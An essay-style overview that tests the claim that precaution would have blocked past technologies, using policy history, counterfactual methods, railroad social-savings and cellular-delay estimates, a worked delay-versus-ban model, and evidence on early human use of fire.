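# Would precaution have stopped fire, gunpowder and the car? Historical counterfactuals on restraining technology early

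## The claim that precaution would have blocked past progress

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a possible harm before scientists have established that the harm is real. Governments have applied it mostly to the environment, food and chemicals. In *Better Never?*, Sam Kazman (2003) traces it to Germany in the late 1970s, where it was called *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight planning. States wrote it into a 1987 agreement on toxic discharges into the North Sea, and in 1992 the United Nations Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro adopted the wording that most later discussions start from. Kazman, a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, told this history to attack the principle.

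Many critics of precaution rely on history. People adopted fire, the steam engine and the car long before anyone understood what those things could do to lungs, cities or the climate, and the critics say people became richer and healthier as a result. They argue that if people had waited for proof of safety, they would still be waiting. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if a past event or choice had been different. Critics use it to warn against restraint today, most recently of artificial intelligence. Restraint means any deliberate limit on developing or using a technology, whether a ban, a delay, a cap on speed or a condition of use. The broad definition matters because people who describe the harm precaution would have done usually have a ban in mind.

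The biggest examples critics of precaution cite are general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of an economy and make many later inventions possible. Losing one would also mean losing whatever people would have built on it.

### The argument and the people who made it

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. When each major technology was new, it carried possible harms that nobody could rule out.
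2. A rule of precaution forbids any technology whose possible harms nobody has ruled out.
3. So the rule, had authorities in the past applied it, would have forbidden every major technology.
4. The benefits of those technologies, taken together, have exceeded their harms.
5. So the rule is a bad one.

Nobody seriously disputes that new technologies were risky. Whether their benefits exceeded their harms has to be estimated, and a counterfactual estimate must meet tests of its own. The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, because a precautionary rule should be judged by the harms it would have prevented as well as the benefits it would have blocked. A rule that did badly on engines might still be worth having for asbestos. But most of the dispute is about how the rule is worded, and whether defenders of precaution mean the same thing by it as critics do.

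Dick Taverne, a member of Britain's House of Lords, made this case in Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002). He was reviewing *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a volume of fourteen case histories from the European Union's environment agency. He accepted much of it, including that governments had ignored early, well-founded warnings about asbestos, with devastating consequences. But he objected to the editors' advice that regulators should allow for ignorance, meaning harms no one has yet imagined, as well as uncertainty. Almost every invention, from fire and the wheel to the motor car and the aeroplane, has had unforeseen and often harmful consequences, he wrote, so a rule against unforeseen harm would become a "principle of inaction". He added that many unforeseen consequences are good, and that nobody expected aspirin to turn out to be a wonder drug.

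The online magazine Spiked campaigned on this idea. It surveyed forty scientists about the inventions that precaution would have prevented, then held a conference in London on 9 May 2003, which ACSH's *Panic on the Streets of London* (2003) announced as "Panic Attack". Ilya Eigenbrot, a science communicator at Imperial College London, named practically all drugs, all flight, "the Otto and Diesel internal combustion engines", nuclear power and the bicycle, in an answer that the cycling trade magazine BikeBiz reprinted. Joe Kaplinsky, a patent analyst, named the discovery of America. Manufacturing Chemist's *hard to swallow* (2003) reported that Stuart Derbyshire of the University of Pittsburgh told the conference that precaution would have prevented trains, because early observers expected passengers to be sick at 30 mph.

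Derbyshire's train and Eigenbrot's engines are different kinds of example, though both men drew the same moral. The sickness never came, so a ban on trains would have been a false positive, a restraint against a harm that doesn't exist. Engines, however, did a great deal of harm. Failing to restrain a real harm in time is a false negative, and anyone defending the engine has to argue that the harm was worth bearing.

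The survey is weak evidence. The British science writer Colin Tudge, who was hostile to it, writes in *Assessing the Risk* that the organisers had invited the forty to describe how awful life would be if precaution had prevailed. According to BikeBiz, the principle was defined as allowing experiments to go ahead only with a guarantee that the outcome would not be harmful. That definition made the answers almost inevitable. The pathologist Sir Colin Berry reasoned from the same standard when he told O'Neill (2004), in *More sorry than safe*, that if everything had to be "absolutely safe, risk-free", buildings would not go up and planes would not leave the ground.

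The philosopher Max More (2010), in *Perils, Part 6*, also argued that people learn about a technology by using it. Doctors, for example, learned about some blood groups only by giving transfusions. Halting an activity stops this learning and so prolongs the uncertainty that was the reason for halting it. More also argued that each technology helps make later ones possible. In his example, fossil fuels are dirty but cleaner than wood, and without them nobody would have the resources and knowledge to move on to solar or nuclear power. He concluded that today's world would not exist if the precautionary principle had been in force at any time in the past.

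Thirteen years later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that precaution "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". He gives no argument for this. He uses fire only as a starting date and does not claim that precaution would have stopped fire itself. Kazman comes closer to claiming this when he retells the myth of Prometheus, whom the gods chained to a cliff for giving fire to mankind, as an early case of enforced precaution. The two men also disagree about where the principle came from. Andreessen wrote that people invented it to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, while Kazman traces it to German environmental planning.

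Gunpowder appears in none of these lists. It is still a useful test of the argument, because the claim that benefits exceeded harms is much harder to defend for gunpowder than for penicillin.

### Which precaution the argument hits

The critics reasonably complain that the precautionary principle is vague. According to a May 2000 paper in *Science*, which More quotes, the principle's greatest problem as a policy tool is its "extreme variability in interpretation". Two wordings cover most of the range.

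The states at Rio agreed that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation; Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* gives the text. This is a weak form of precaution, because it removes one excuse for inaction but does not require anyone to forbid anything. To use it against Nikolaus Otto's engine in the 1870s, a government would have needed an identified threat of serious damage and a measure worth its cost. Taverne's unforeseen harms would not have triggered the rule, since a government cannot cite a threat that no one has thought of.

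The Wingspread Statement of 1998 goes further. The version quoted in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control* (Kyler, 2026) omits the words "serious" and "cost-effective". Under it, any threat of harm to health or the environment calls for precautionary measures, and the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". People commonly take this to mean strong precaution, the rule that no one may proceed with an activity until they have shown that it is safe. But the statement leaves the choice of measure open, so a warning label or a monitoring scheme would count. The claim that it would have blocked engines therefore assumes that a proponent who fails to prove safety faces a ban.

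Kazman compares shifting the burden of proof to a court injunction. Someone who wants a judge to stop an activity before it has hurt anyone must make a strong case, and pays for the damage if the case turns out to be wrong. Under strong precaution, the state issues the injunction and the innovator has to argue against it. Henk van den Belt (2003), in *Debating the Precautionary Principle*, similarly described the choice as one between "guilty until proven innocent" and the reverse.

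Defenders and critics of the precautionary principle disagree about how much proof of safety it requires from the innovator. In *Use and Abuse of the Precautionary Principle*, Peter Saunders, a mathematician at King's College London, thought it common sense not to go ahead with something new until "reasonably convinced" that it is safe. Kazman takes the standard to be certainty, and the Spiked survey takes it to be a guarantee. If the principle requires certainty, the argument from history succeeds almost trivially, because nobody has ever been certain that a knife was safe. Under Saunders's standard, each technology has to be judged separately, and a Victorian who compared the first motor cars with a runaway horse might well have been reasonably convinced that the cars were safe.

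Kazman answers that the wordings make little difference in practice, because under all of them the innovator carries the burden. The Rio text has no such clause, so this can only be a claim about how officials and campaigners behave. The claim has some support. Butterflies and Wheels' *The precautionary principle* collected definitions from 2003 newspapers, including the *Toronto Star*'s: "Nothing should ever be done until it has been proved safe." Taverne, in Prospect, cites Peter Melchett, formerly of Greenpeace, who told a House of Lords committee that the organisation's opposition to genetically modified crops was permanent and that no evidence could change it. More recently, a Hawaii bill on artificial intelligence, quoted in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, would have required "affirmative proof of safety" from developers. People do hold the strong version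 of the principle, and legislators try to enact it, but it is only one of several versions, and refuting it does not refute Rio's.

The claim also relies on the assumption that precaution means a ban. The classic example in AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) is the nineteenth-century rule that a man with a red flag must walk in front of a vehicle. By AEI's account the rule was costly and rather foolish, since lawmakers had reached for a remedy against runaway horses, but it set a condition on using vehicles and still allowed them on the road. Stirling (2016) complains that critics of precaution often pay little attention to the form it takes in a given setting, and the historical argument is open to that complaint. For example, More writes that after a patient died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, the American drug regulator set the whole field back by years, when it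 could have asked for fuller informed consent or added safeguards. Those measures are also restraints, so he was arguing for milder precaution.

### Could anyone have seen the benefits coming?

Tudge replied to the forty scientists within about a week of the conference. He wrote that all sensible versions of the principle include some notion of cost-effectiveness, so the rule is to refuse a risk when it brings no obvious gain. Penicillin passes this test easily. When Fleming discovered it in the 1920s, children were dying of diphtheria and whooping cough, and any wound could turn septic. When others made it into a practical drug during the Second World War, infection threatened to kill more people than the bombs. Tudge thought the other inventions on the list, from the light bulb to the measles vaccine, would also have passed, because their promise was obvious and the perceived risks were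 small by comparison.

For medicines this seems right. Taverne cited penicillin, the product of Fleming's carelessness, as an example of the unforeseen, but he was speaking of its discovery. By the time anyone had to decide whether to inject it into patients, everybody knew what it was for. The same holds for vaccines and blood transfusion, which were developed in response to suffering that already existed.

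Tudge's argument is harder to apply to general-purpose technologies. Otto's engine of 1876 was a stationary machine that gave small workshops power without a boiler. An official weighing its modest convenience against some noise, fumes and risk of fire would probably have let it through. The official would not have considered tractors, aeroplanes and ambulances, or road deaths and carbon dioxide. Tudge can therefore say that his rule would have spared the engine, but not that it would have done so because the promise was plain, since most of the engine's benefits and dangers were not yet visible.

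The OECD's *The PP and innovation* describes a thought experiment in which a modern regulator, with present-day science to go on, must decide whether to approve the first steam engine for a railway or a mill. The OECD suggests that the regulator could very well refuse, judging the risk of global warming unacceptable whatever the benefits. Yet the same engines brought industrialisation, an escape from general scarcity and, in many countries, wider political freedom. Nobody in the early 1800s could have predicted either the warming or these benefits, let alone put probabilities on them. Better foresight would not obviously have helped the steam engine's case, which is uncomfortable for both defenders and critics of precaution. Critics usually assume that anyone who knew how things turned out would have approved the engine.

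Tudge's rule also depends on who judges the gain. He applied it to genetically modified crops and rejected them because their benefits were far from clear. Skiing is dangerous but exhilarating, he wrote, and he asked where the exhilaration was in GM soya. More's objection to such tests is that what counts as necessary depends on who is judging. Tudge also had the advantage of approving the old inventions after at least decades of use had settled the matter.

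The Australian economist John Quiggin defended precaution against Andreessen. He reads the principle as placing a burden of proof on innovators, which should vary by field. Many people support making drug companies show in advance that a new medicine is safe, but hardly anyone would ask this of a new restaurant menu. In finance, the default is to permit whatever complies with the existing rules, which Quiggin thinks turned out very badly in the years before the global financial crisis. With genetically modified food, early caution allowed time for research that showed fairly convincingly that it was as safe as any other food.

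This narrows the argument. If strong precaution applies only to medicines and a few other fields, it would not have applied to the wheel. Quiggin does not settle how to classify a technology that belongs to no single field. An engine can power an ambulance or a tank, and by the time its uses are clear, it is too late to demand proof in advance.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the OECD cites on the "paralysing effect" of strong precaution, argues that the principle rules out every option, because every option carries some possible harm, including a ban. Banning the car, for example, would have kept horses in the streets, with the dung and bolting that AEI recalls. A government that could take no step until someone had proved it safe could neither permit the car nor ban it.

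Critics of precaution often quote the objection that its strong form forbids restraint along with everything else, but this objection also weakens their historical argument. If it is right, strong precaution gives no verdict on engines, so it can't be said to rule them out. To conclude that precaution would have prevented a century of progress, critics must also assume that officials applying the rule would have looked hard at the dangers of new technology and overlooked those of the old. More and Kazman both assert this. Kazman's example is American fuel-economy standards, which, by his account of a 2001 National Academy of Sciences study, contributed to about 2,000 road deaths a year by making cars lighter. He says a private product with that record would have been off the market overnight. He may well be right about how regulators behave, but that is an empirical claim about institutions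 and doesn't follow from the wording of the principle.

### Trial and error, and the trouble with correcting late

The list of inventions rests on a view about where safety comes from, which the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky stated most fully in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He called the demand for proof in advance "trial without error". In the passages that Reason quotes, he argues that its direct consequence is that people who must know how a thing will turn out before they do it cannot do anything. The indirect consequence is that if trying new things becomes harder, people will depart less often from what they already do, and existing hazards will go on causing harm that repeated trials might have reduced.

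On this view, people produce safety by trying, failing on a small scale, noticing, and changing the design. Surgeons, for example, made open-heart surgery safe by performing it. Safety cannot be a condition of starting, because before the start there is nothing to learn from. Wildavsky's followers therefore regard the historical examples as more than a list of lucky escapes.

However, the method works only if people can see the error and trace it to its cause, and if enough of the world is left unharmed to use the lesson. A local harm meets the second requirement almost by definition, because it leaves most of the world untouched and able to learn from it. When a boiler bursts in one mill, for example, the owners of other mills are warned. A global harm reaches all or most of humanity, whether fast or slowly, and may leave nobody unharmed to use the lesson. Taverne's own review includes a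 case that strains both requirements, the damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals in wide industrial use. The damage was discovered by accident and came as a complete surprise.

Even a visible error may be hard to correct. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a young technology cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma affects both strong precaution, which requires knowledge of harms when people have the least of it, and Wildavsky's remedy, which relies on correcting errors when that is hardest to do.

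The journalist Michael Pollan saw this pattern in disputes over antibiotics in livestock feed. He observed that the harm is often done long before the scientific evidence arrives, and that once a product is on sale, the public has to produce that evidence. The European Environment Agency, which published the case histories Taverne reviewed, found much the same in most of its cases. According to the OECD, the agency reports that by the time there was strong evidence of cause, the damage had spread well beyond what people first noticed. Manufacturers had often changed the technology by then and could again claim it was safe. The agency recommends acting on weaker evidence and expects this to help innovation, though More would expect the opposite.

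Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they could still correct later, and to keep those they had from becoming too entrenched to change. The OECD's imaginary regulator takes a similar approach. It could license the steam engine, order periodic reviews of its effects on health and the environment, and run small pilots first, rather than approve or refuse it outright. These restraints would have blocked very little, but it is less clear how much harm they would have detected. A review of the mills in the 1820s would have found burst boilers, smoke and mangled hands, but not the effect on the climate.

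## How the cost of a restraint that never happened is estimated

Anyone who says that precaution would have deprived humanity of the steam engine is comparing the real world with an imagined one. To quantify the difference, they must specify who restrains what, from when and for how long, and then describe the world that follows, including what people would have used instead. The cost of the restraint is the net benefit (gains minus harms) of the real world minus the net benefit of the imagined one.

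Suppose that the British Parliament had refused to license any passenger railway between 1830 and 1840. Travellers would have kept using stagecoaches and coastal ships. Some of the money that went into track would have gone into canals and turnpike roads, and some engineers might have worked harder on steam carriages. The loss is therefore only the value of the railways beyond that of these substitutes, for those ten years and for as long afterwards as the late start held the network back. It also includes the deaths that coaches would have caused in place of trains, minus the deaths that trains caused in those years.

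Eigenbrot's answer to the Spiked survey leaves out nearly all of this. He doesn't say which authority would have banned the Otto engine, when, or what people would have used instead. He may still be right, but readers can't check his claim.

Good records can make the comparison between what happened and what would have happened quite exact. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, describes how the historian Jay Winter measured British losses in the First World War. Winter used life-insurance data from the decade of peace before 1914 to project how many people of each age would have died in peacetime, then compared the projection with the actual death rates. The same method can't be used to estimate the cost of forgoing engines, because there are no records of an industrial society without them.

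### Six tests for an imagined past

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for counterfactual claims in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). They were thinking of wars and diplomatic crises, but the tests also apply to technology.

1. Clarity: state exactly what changes and what follows from it, one cause at a time. "Parliament licenses no passenger railway before 1840, so fares from Liverpool to Manchester are higher in 1839" passes, and "precaution stops the railway" fails.
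2. Internal consistency: the assumptions that lead from the change to the result must agree with one another and with the change. A government that bans the car as too risky cannot, in the same scenario, welcome the aeroplane.
3. Minimal change to history: alter as few well-established facts as possible. A stricter speed limit for early cars needs a few more votes in Parliament, whereas a safety agency for gunpowder needs a different Middle Ages.
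4. Fit with theory: the links must agree with well-established general knowledge. If lorries had vanished in 1920, demand for rail freight would have risen, and a scenario in which it stays put contradicts basic economics.
5. Fit with statistics: the links must agree with known frequencies. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a scenario in which every delayed drug is another penicillin is not credible.
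6. Testable implications: the links should have consequences that someone can check in the real world. If a lack of railways would have held farming back, land that got a railway late should have gained value later than similar land that got one early.

The standard example of the consistency test is the philosopher Jon Elster's objection to the idea that Americans without railroads would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. He argued that if need could produce the car fifty years early, it would also produce the railroad, so the same theory of invention can't be used to describe an America without railroads. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, thinks this goes too far. In his view, one should imagine changing only the one thing and keep every theory about the world. When we ask what would have happened if a car had hit a wall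 at 40 km/h instead of 100, we don't suppose that the laws of physics were different.

Virmajoki seems to be right about legal restraints. A ban on railways would not have made engineers less inventive, so an early car is at least possible. However, a government cautious enough to ban trains would hardly have allowed petrol cars. Defenders of precaution who imagine a world with early cars and excellent canals are assuming that officials would have feared only the train. Critics who imagine officials blocking every new machine face Sunstein's objection that the old ways carried risks too.

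Lebow, a political scientist, is pessimistic about long counterfactuals even when they are consistent. In his example, Mozart lives to sixty-five, which leads to a new style of art, a weaker nationalism and eventually a Europe without the Holocaust. If each of five steps has an even chance, the whole chain has a probability of about 3 per cent, and with eight steps it falls below half of 1 per cent. More claims that each technology helps make later ones possible, which makes it easy to build similar chains, such as one from a ban on steam to a smaller chemical industry to a world without antibiotics. But the arithmetic applies only to one route. People might have missed out on antibiotics by another route, or found them without steam.

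Lebow also doubts that anyone can change one thing and hold everything else constant. If Nixon had been elected president in 1960, he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he might also have overthrown Castro the year before, in which case there would have been no missiles there. Later events can also undo the imagined result. According to two historians whom Lebow cites, the Spanish Armada could have landed an army and conquered England, but Spain would soon have lost the country again. Similarly, if one government bans a technology and its neighbours keep using it, the technology may return, and the country then loses little more than some years of use.

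Lebow thinks it is unrealistic to demand that counterfactuals fit theory and statistics, because scholars of politics agree on hardly any general laws. During the Cold War, rival schools of Soviet studies each produced counterfactuals that suited their own views. Economists are somewhat better placed, at least for goods with recorded prices and quantities. Their best-known counterfactual is about the railroad.

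### What the railroads were worth

As a graduate student around 1960, the economic historian Robert Fogel pointed out that the spread of railroads did not prove that American economic growth had depended on them. If trains had been slightly cheaper than canal boats and otherwise identical, everyone would have used them, but the country would have gained almost nothing. Many historians at the time took the railroads' importance for granted, and the economist Walt Rostow called them decisive in the American economy's take-off into sustained growth.

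Fogel's measure was the social saving, which Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines as the extra amount a society would have to pay to do what it did with an innovation, without it:

Social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × quantity used with the new technology

If a million people each pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million. Economists usually state this saving as a share of one year's national income.

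Fogel compared what Americans paid to ship goods by rail in 1890 with what it would have cost to ship the same goods between the same places by other means. The saving from rail depended almost entirely on which alternative he assumed. With wagons as the only alternative, it came to more than a third of national income. When he assumed that boats could carry the farm produce that moved between regions, the saving on that trade was about 1 per cent of national income.

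Fogel therefore worked out in detail how farm goods would have moved without railroads. Wagons were so expensive that farming would have paid only within about forty miles of navigable water, but according to National Review, 76 per cent of the farmland of 1890 lay that close to a canal or river. Using detailed maps, Fogel planned 37 more canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that he thought would have been worth digging. He also assumed that people would have improved more of the roads. Some land would still have dropped out of farming, and he left its shipments out of the calculation because the railroad's benefit to that land could not exceed the value of its crops. With these adjustments, the estimated saving from railroads on farm trade within regions fell as low as 0.8 per cent of national output.

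Without the adjustments, and with a rough extension to all other freight but not to passengers, Fogel's estimated total loss was at most 4.7 per cent of output in 1890. He concluded in his 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, that no single innovation, including the railroad, had been indispensable to the country's growth. Losing 4.7 per cent of output every year is a large loss, but far smaller than losing an industrial economy.

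The method overstates the loss in one respect, because it assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. In fact they would have shipped less, and on each shipment they gave up they would have lost only its benefit. Leunig calculates the error assuming that spending on a good stays the same whatever its price. If the innovation cuts the price by a tenth, the true gain to consumers is 95 per cent of the social saving. If it cuts the price by half, the true gain is 69 per cent, and if it cuts the price to a tenth, only 26 per cent. The figure is therefore most misleading for inventions that change prices most, which critics of precaution like to cite. An overestimate suited Fogel because he wanted to show that the saving was small even when overstated.

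Other objections would raise the figure. Social saving counts only the gain to people who ship goods, but cheap freight can also make other businesses more efficient. Leunig gives the example of Sears, which offered perhaps 40,000 products in its 1897 mail-order catalogue and could hardly have operated by canal boat. The economist Paul David suggested that such effects might make the true benefit ten times as large, though he did not name an industry in which they had occurred. The measure also leaves out the move from farms to factories, which may have mattered more than growth itself. Fogel also assumed that canals could have carried far more traffic at the same cost per ton, when queues at the locks would have made them more expensive and bigger boats would have offset some of that.

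### Why the answers are so far apart

Economists have also tried the method on other countries and other inventions, from steam engines to the cinema. Leunig collects many of their results, which vary enormously:

| What disappears | Place and year | Yearly loss, as a share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads (Fogel) | United States, 1890 | at most 5% |
| Railroads (Albert Fishlow) | United States, 1890 | about 10% |
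| Railways | Brazil, 1913 | over 40% in the highest estimate |
| Railways | China, 1933 | 0.5% |
| Steam engines | Britain, 1800 | 0.2% |
| Turnpike roads | England, 1815 | at least 1.65% |

Fogel's and Fishlow's estimates for the same country in the same year differ by a factor of two, though Leunig regards the two as equally able scholars who made different but defensible assumptions. Brazil's figure is high mainly because the country had few canals, so its railways replaced carts and mules. William Summerhill, the economist who estimated it, also gave a second figure half as large, using different freight costs. China's figure could be low because the country had good waterways or because it had built too few railways to matter.

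The date of the estimate matters just as much. In 1800 there were no railways or steamships, and all of James Watt's engines together had about 12,000 horsepower. Banning steam engines that year would have cost Britain only 0.2 per cent of its output, which is why turnpike roads appear eight times as valuable as steam in the table. The figure is probably sound for 1800, but it is useless as a guide to 1900. A one-year social saving measures the output lost by doing without a technology for that year, so neither side can treat it as the cost of never having had the technology.

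More recent work on the American railroads relies less on hypothetical canals and more on what happened when real railroads arrived. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, which reuses Fogel's title, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) built a database of transport routes and calculated each county's "market access", which rises as trade with other counties becomes cheaper, and rises more when those counties are large markets. They then examined how the value of farmland changed as the network grew and access improved, which is close to what Tetlock and Belkin meant by a testable implication. They estimated that removing every railroad in 1890, the year Fogel also used, would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 per cent, and that extra canals would have made up little of the loss. This figure cannot be compared directly with Fogel's 4.7 per cent, because the two are shares of different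 things and farmland was only one part of the nation's wealth.

The larger disagreement with Fogel is about manufacturing. In *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg used county census data on industries and found "much larger" gains to the whole economy than earlier economists had. Fogel's calculation assumes that the workers and materials in a growing factory are worth exactly what they cost, so the factory's growth adds nothing beyond cheaper freight. Hornbeck and Rotemberg argue that many counties were using too little labour and capital, so an extra worker produced goods worth more than his wage. When a railroad let factories in those counties expand, the economy also gained that difference.

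If they are right, social saving can badly understate the value of a general-purpose technology, even though it overstates the value of cheaper freight. Fogel's small number is therefore weak evidence that societies can do without a major technology at little cost. But he was still right that anyone who imagines history without a technology must also describe what would have taken its place.

### A delay that did happen

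American regulation of cellular telephones is an example of a restraint that lasted for a known period and then ended. Engineers could have put a cellular network into operation by the early 1970s, but no American could subscribe to one until 1983. The Federal Communications Commission, which controls the American airwaves, could not decide whether to give the whole market to AT&T, which had invented the system, to shut AT&T out, or to let rivals compete with it. This indecision delayed the service by seven to ten years, according to Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997). During the delay, people in Scandinavia and Japan were making cellular calls on equipment from AT&T's laboratories.

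Nobody can buy a service before it exists, so Hausman treated its introduction as a fall in price from the level at which nobody would subscribe. The gain to consumers is the total difference between the most each would have paid and what each did pay. Using prices and subscriber numbers from the thirty largest American metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993, he found that a 10 per cent rise in price cut subscriptions by about 5 per cent. He then had to guess the shape of the demand curve at prices far higher than anyone had charged. A straight line gave a gain of about $24 billion a year, roughly what subscribers were spending on the service, and a curved one gave about $50 billion.

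He then estimated what Americans lost in 1983 because the service was not already ten years old. Assuming 1994 demand and prices, the loss for that year was $49.8 billion in 1994 dollars. With prices 50% higher, it was $33.5 billion, and with half the demand as well, it was $16.7 billion. He put the cost of the whole delay at close to $100 billion.

Hausman was not a neutral party, since he had testified for the local telephone companies in a dispute over the same commission's later pricing rules. But the economist Ariel Pakes, who commented on the paper, found the lower figures believable even though he disliked much of the statistical method. He found it hard to imagine that the businessperson who most valued a mobile phone would not have paid over $100 a month for it. Pakes also objected that Hausman never considered the possible benefits of the delay, such as keeping one company from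 dominating the market or charging more for ordinary calls. He doubted that these benefits came close to the loss.

The telephone case is good evidence that delay can be very expensive, but it says little about precaution, because the commission was worried about competition and was not trying to find out whether the telephone was dangerous. There was therefore no averted injury to weigh against the cost. The commission also could not have calculated that cost in time. Around the break-up of AT&T in the early 1980s, the company expected about 1 million cellular subscribers in 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996. Pakes pointed out that Hausman's method needs sales data, so an economist can apply it only after the delay is over.

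### A ten-year delay and a ban

The difference between postponing a technology and never having it is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a technology's net benefit is 1 unit in its first year, 2 in its second, and so on up to 50 in year 50, then stays at 50. These figures leave out, for now, one large harm the technology might also do.

A ten-year delay pushes the climb back by ten years. People lose 55 units in the first ten years, when they have nothing. For the next forty years they get 10 fewer units a year, which adds 400, and the gap then closes over another ten years, which adds 45. The total loss is 500 units, however long people go on using the technology.

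A ban that lasts until year 200 loses all 8,775 units up to that date, 1,275 from the climb and 7,500 from the 150 years at the top. If people then have to start the climb from the bottom, they lose another 1,225 units on the way up.

Now suppose that without restraint the technology causes 15 units of harm a year for 60 years, or 900 in total, and that a restraint gives people a chance to find the cause of the harm and remove it.

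| Restraint | Benefit lost | Harm averted | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year delay that averts all the harm | 500 | 900 | +400 |
| Ten-year delay that averts half the harm | 500 | 450 | −50 |
| Ban to year 200 that averts all the harm | 8,775 | 900 | −7,875 |

The delay is worthwhile if it averts more than five-ninths of the harm. If nobody knows whether the harm is real, but ten years of study would certainly remove it, the delay is worthwhile when the chance that the harm is real exceeds five-ninths. An even chance is therefore not quite enough, at least before counting the value of keeping the choice open. A critic who picks only technologies whose feared harms never came is in effect assuming that the chance is zero.

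These results depend on how the delayed technology catches up. If engineers at home or abroad keep improving it during the delay, people may start in year 11 at the level they would have reached without the delay. The delay then loses only the 55 units of the first ten years, and even the version that averts half the harm is clearly worthwhile. Hausman's telephones fall in between, because the equipment was ready in 1983 but the number of subscribers still had to grow from nothing.

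Timing also matters, because economists usually count a distant gain or loss for less than an immediate one. At a discount of 3 per cent a year, the ten-year delay costs about 226 units. The harm amounts to about 415 units if it begins at once, so the delay is still worthwhile, but only about 127 if it begins forty years later, which is too little to justify the delay. Discounting also narrows the gap between the costs of the two restraints. The ban costs about 880 units, about four times as much as the delay, compared with seventeen times without discounting.

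Even so, the argument from history owes much of its force to treating a delay as a ban. People who say that humanity would still be waiting for the engine or the aeroplane are counting everything the machine has done since as a loss caused by precaution, which is the 8,775 figure. For many of the restraints proposed or imposed, the loss is closer to the 500 figure, and for a condition of use, such as an inspection or a speed limit, it may be smaller still.

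Critics reply that a delay with no fixed end can turn into a ban without anyone choosing one. A regulator as immovable as Melchett was on genetically modified crops would never have a reason to lift a moratorium. The American telephone delay had no end date either. Hausman thinks it might have lasted longer if other countries had not started their own services, which put pressure on the commission to decide.

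## Fire: a technology nobody was in a position to forbid

Fire is the oldest and most poorly documented technology that critics of precaution cite. Taverne listed it among inventions with unforeseen consequences, and Andreessen dates the start of human progress to it. Nobody knows when people first used fire, and archaeologists' estimates of when they came to rely on it differ by hundreds of thousands of years.

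### When people used fire, and when they made it

People can use fire without knowing how to make it, by carrying a burning branch home from a lightning fire and feeding it for weeks. The oldest traces are at most evidence of using fire, not of making it. *The discovery of fire by humans* reviews two Kenyan sites, about 1.5 million years old, with burnt sediment, heat-altered stone tools and lumps of baked clay. Both sites are in the open, where a natural fire could have left some or all of these traces.

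Caves give better evidence, because wildfires don't burn deep inside them. At Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, archaeologists had already found ash and burnt bone in a layer about a million years old. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on small animal bones from a deeper layer, between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old. Owls had dropped the bones on the cave floor in their pellets. Burnt bone glows under blue light when viewed through a red filter, and unburnt bone does not. All 32 of the white and grey bones from the deeper layer glowed, and a separate infrared test also identified all of them as burnt. The team thinks people this early could probably only take fire from wildfires, carry it home and keep it until it went out.

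The date when people began using fire regularly is harder to establish. *Man the Fat Hunter* puts regular use in Europe and the Levant at around 400,000 years ago, with only isolated cases before that. In *Sparking ancient fires*, the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks puts widespread use much earlier, after about 800,000 years ago. He relies particularly on Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, a site about 790,000 years old where people gathered suitable wood and cooked plants and fish. He argues that the "first" evidence of a behaviour often reflects what happens to survive in the ground. Sandgathe (2017) doubts that there was a single date after which all humans used fire.

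In December 2025 a team led by the British Museum reported in *Nature* what may be the oldest evidence of people making fire, from a former clay pit near Barnham in Suffolk. Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago* describes how the evidence accumulated. In 2014 the team found heat-shattered flint, which a natural fire could explain. In 2017 they found bits of iron pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck against flint. In 2021 the archaeologist Nick Ashton noticed reddened clay, and chemical tests suggested that fires had heated it several times to more than 700°C. Pyrite is extremely rare in the area, so the team concluded that someone had brought it there, probably an early Neanderthal. According to the University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025), the oldest evidence known before then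 came from northern France and was about 50,000 years old.

Wil Roebroeks, an expert on prehistoric fire, says the team "seem to be stretching the evidence" (Metcalfe, 2025, *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making*). Hawks points out that the two fragments are now iron oxides that have kept the shape of the pyrite, and that one of them was found on the surface. He still believes that people were making fire long before Barnham, because groups that organised their lives around fire needed a reliable supply.

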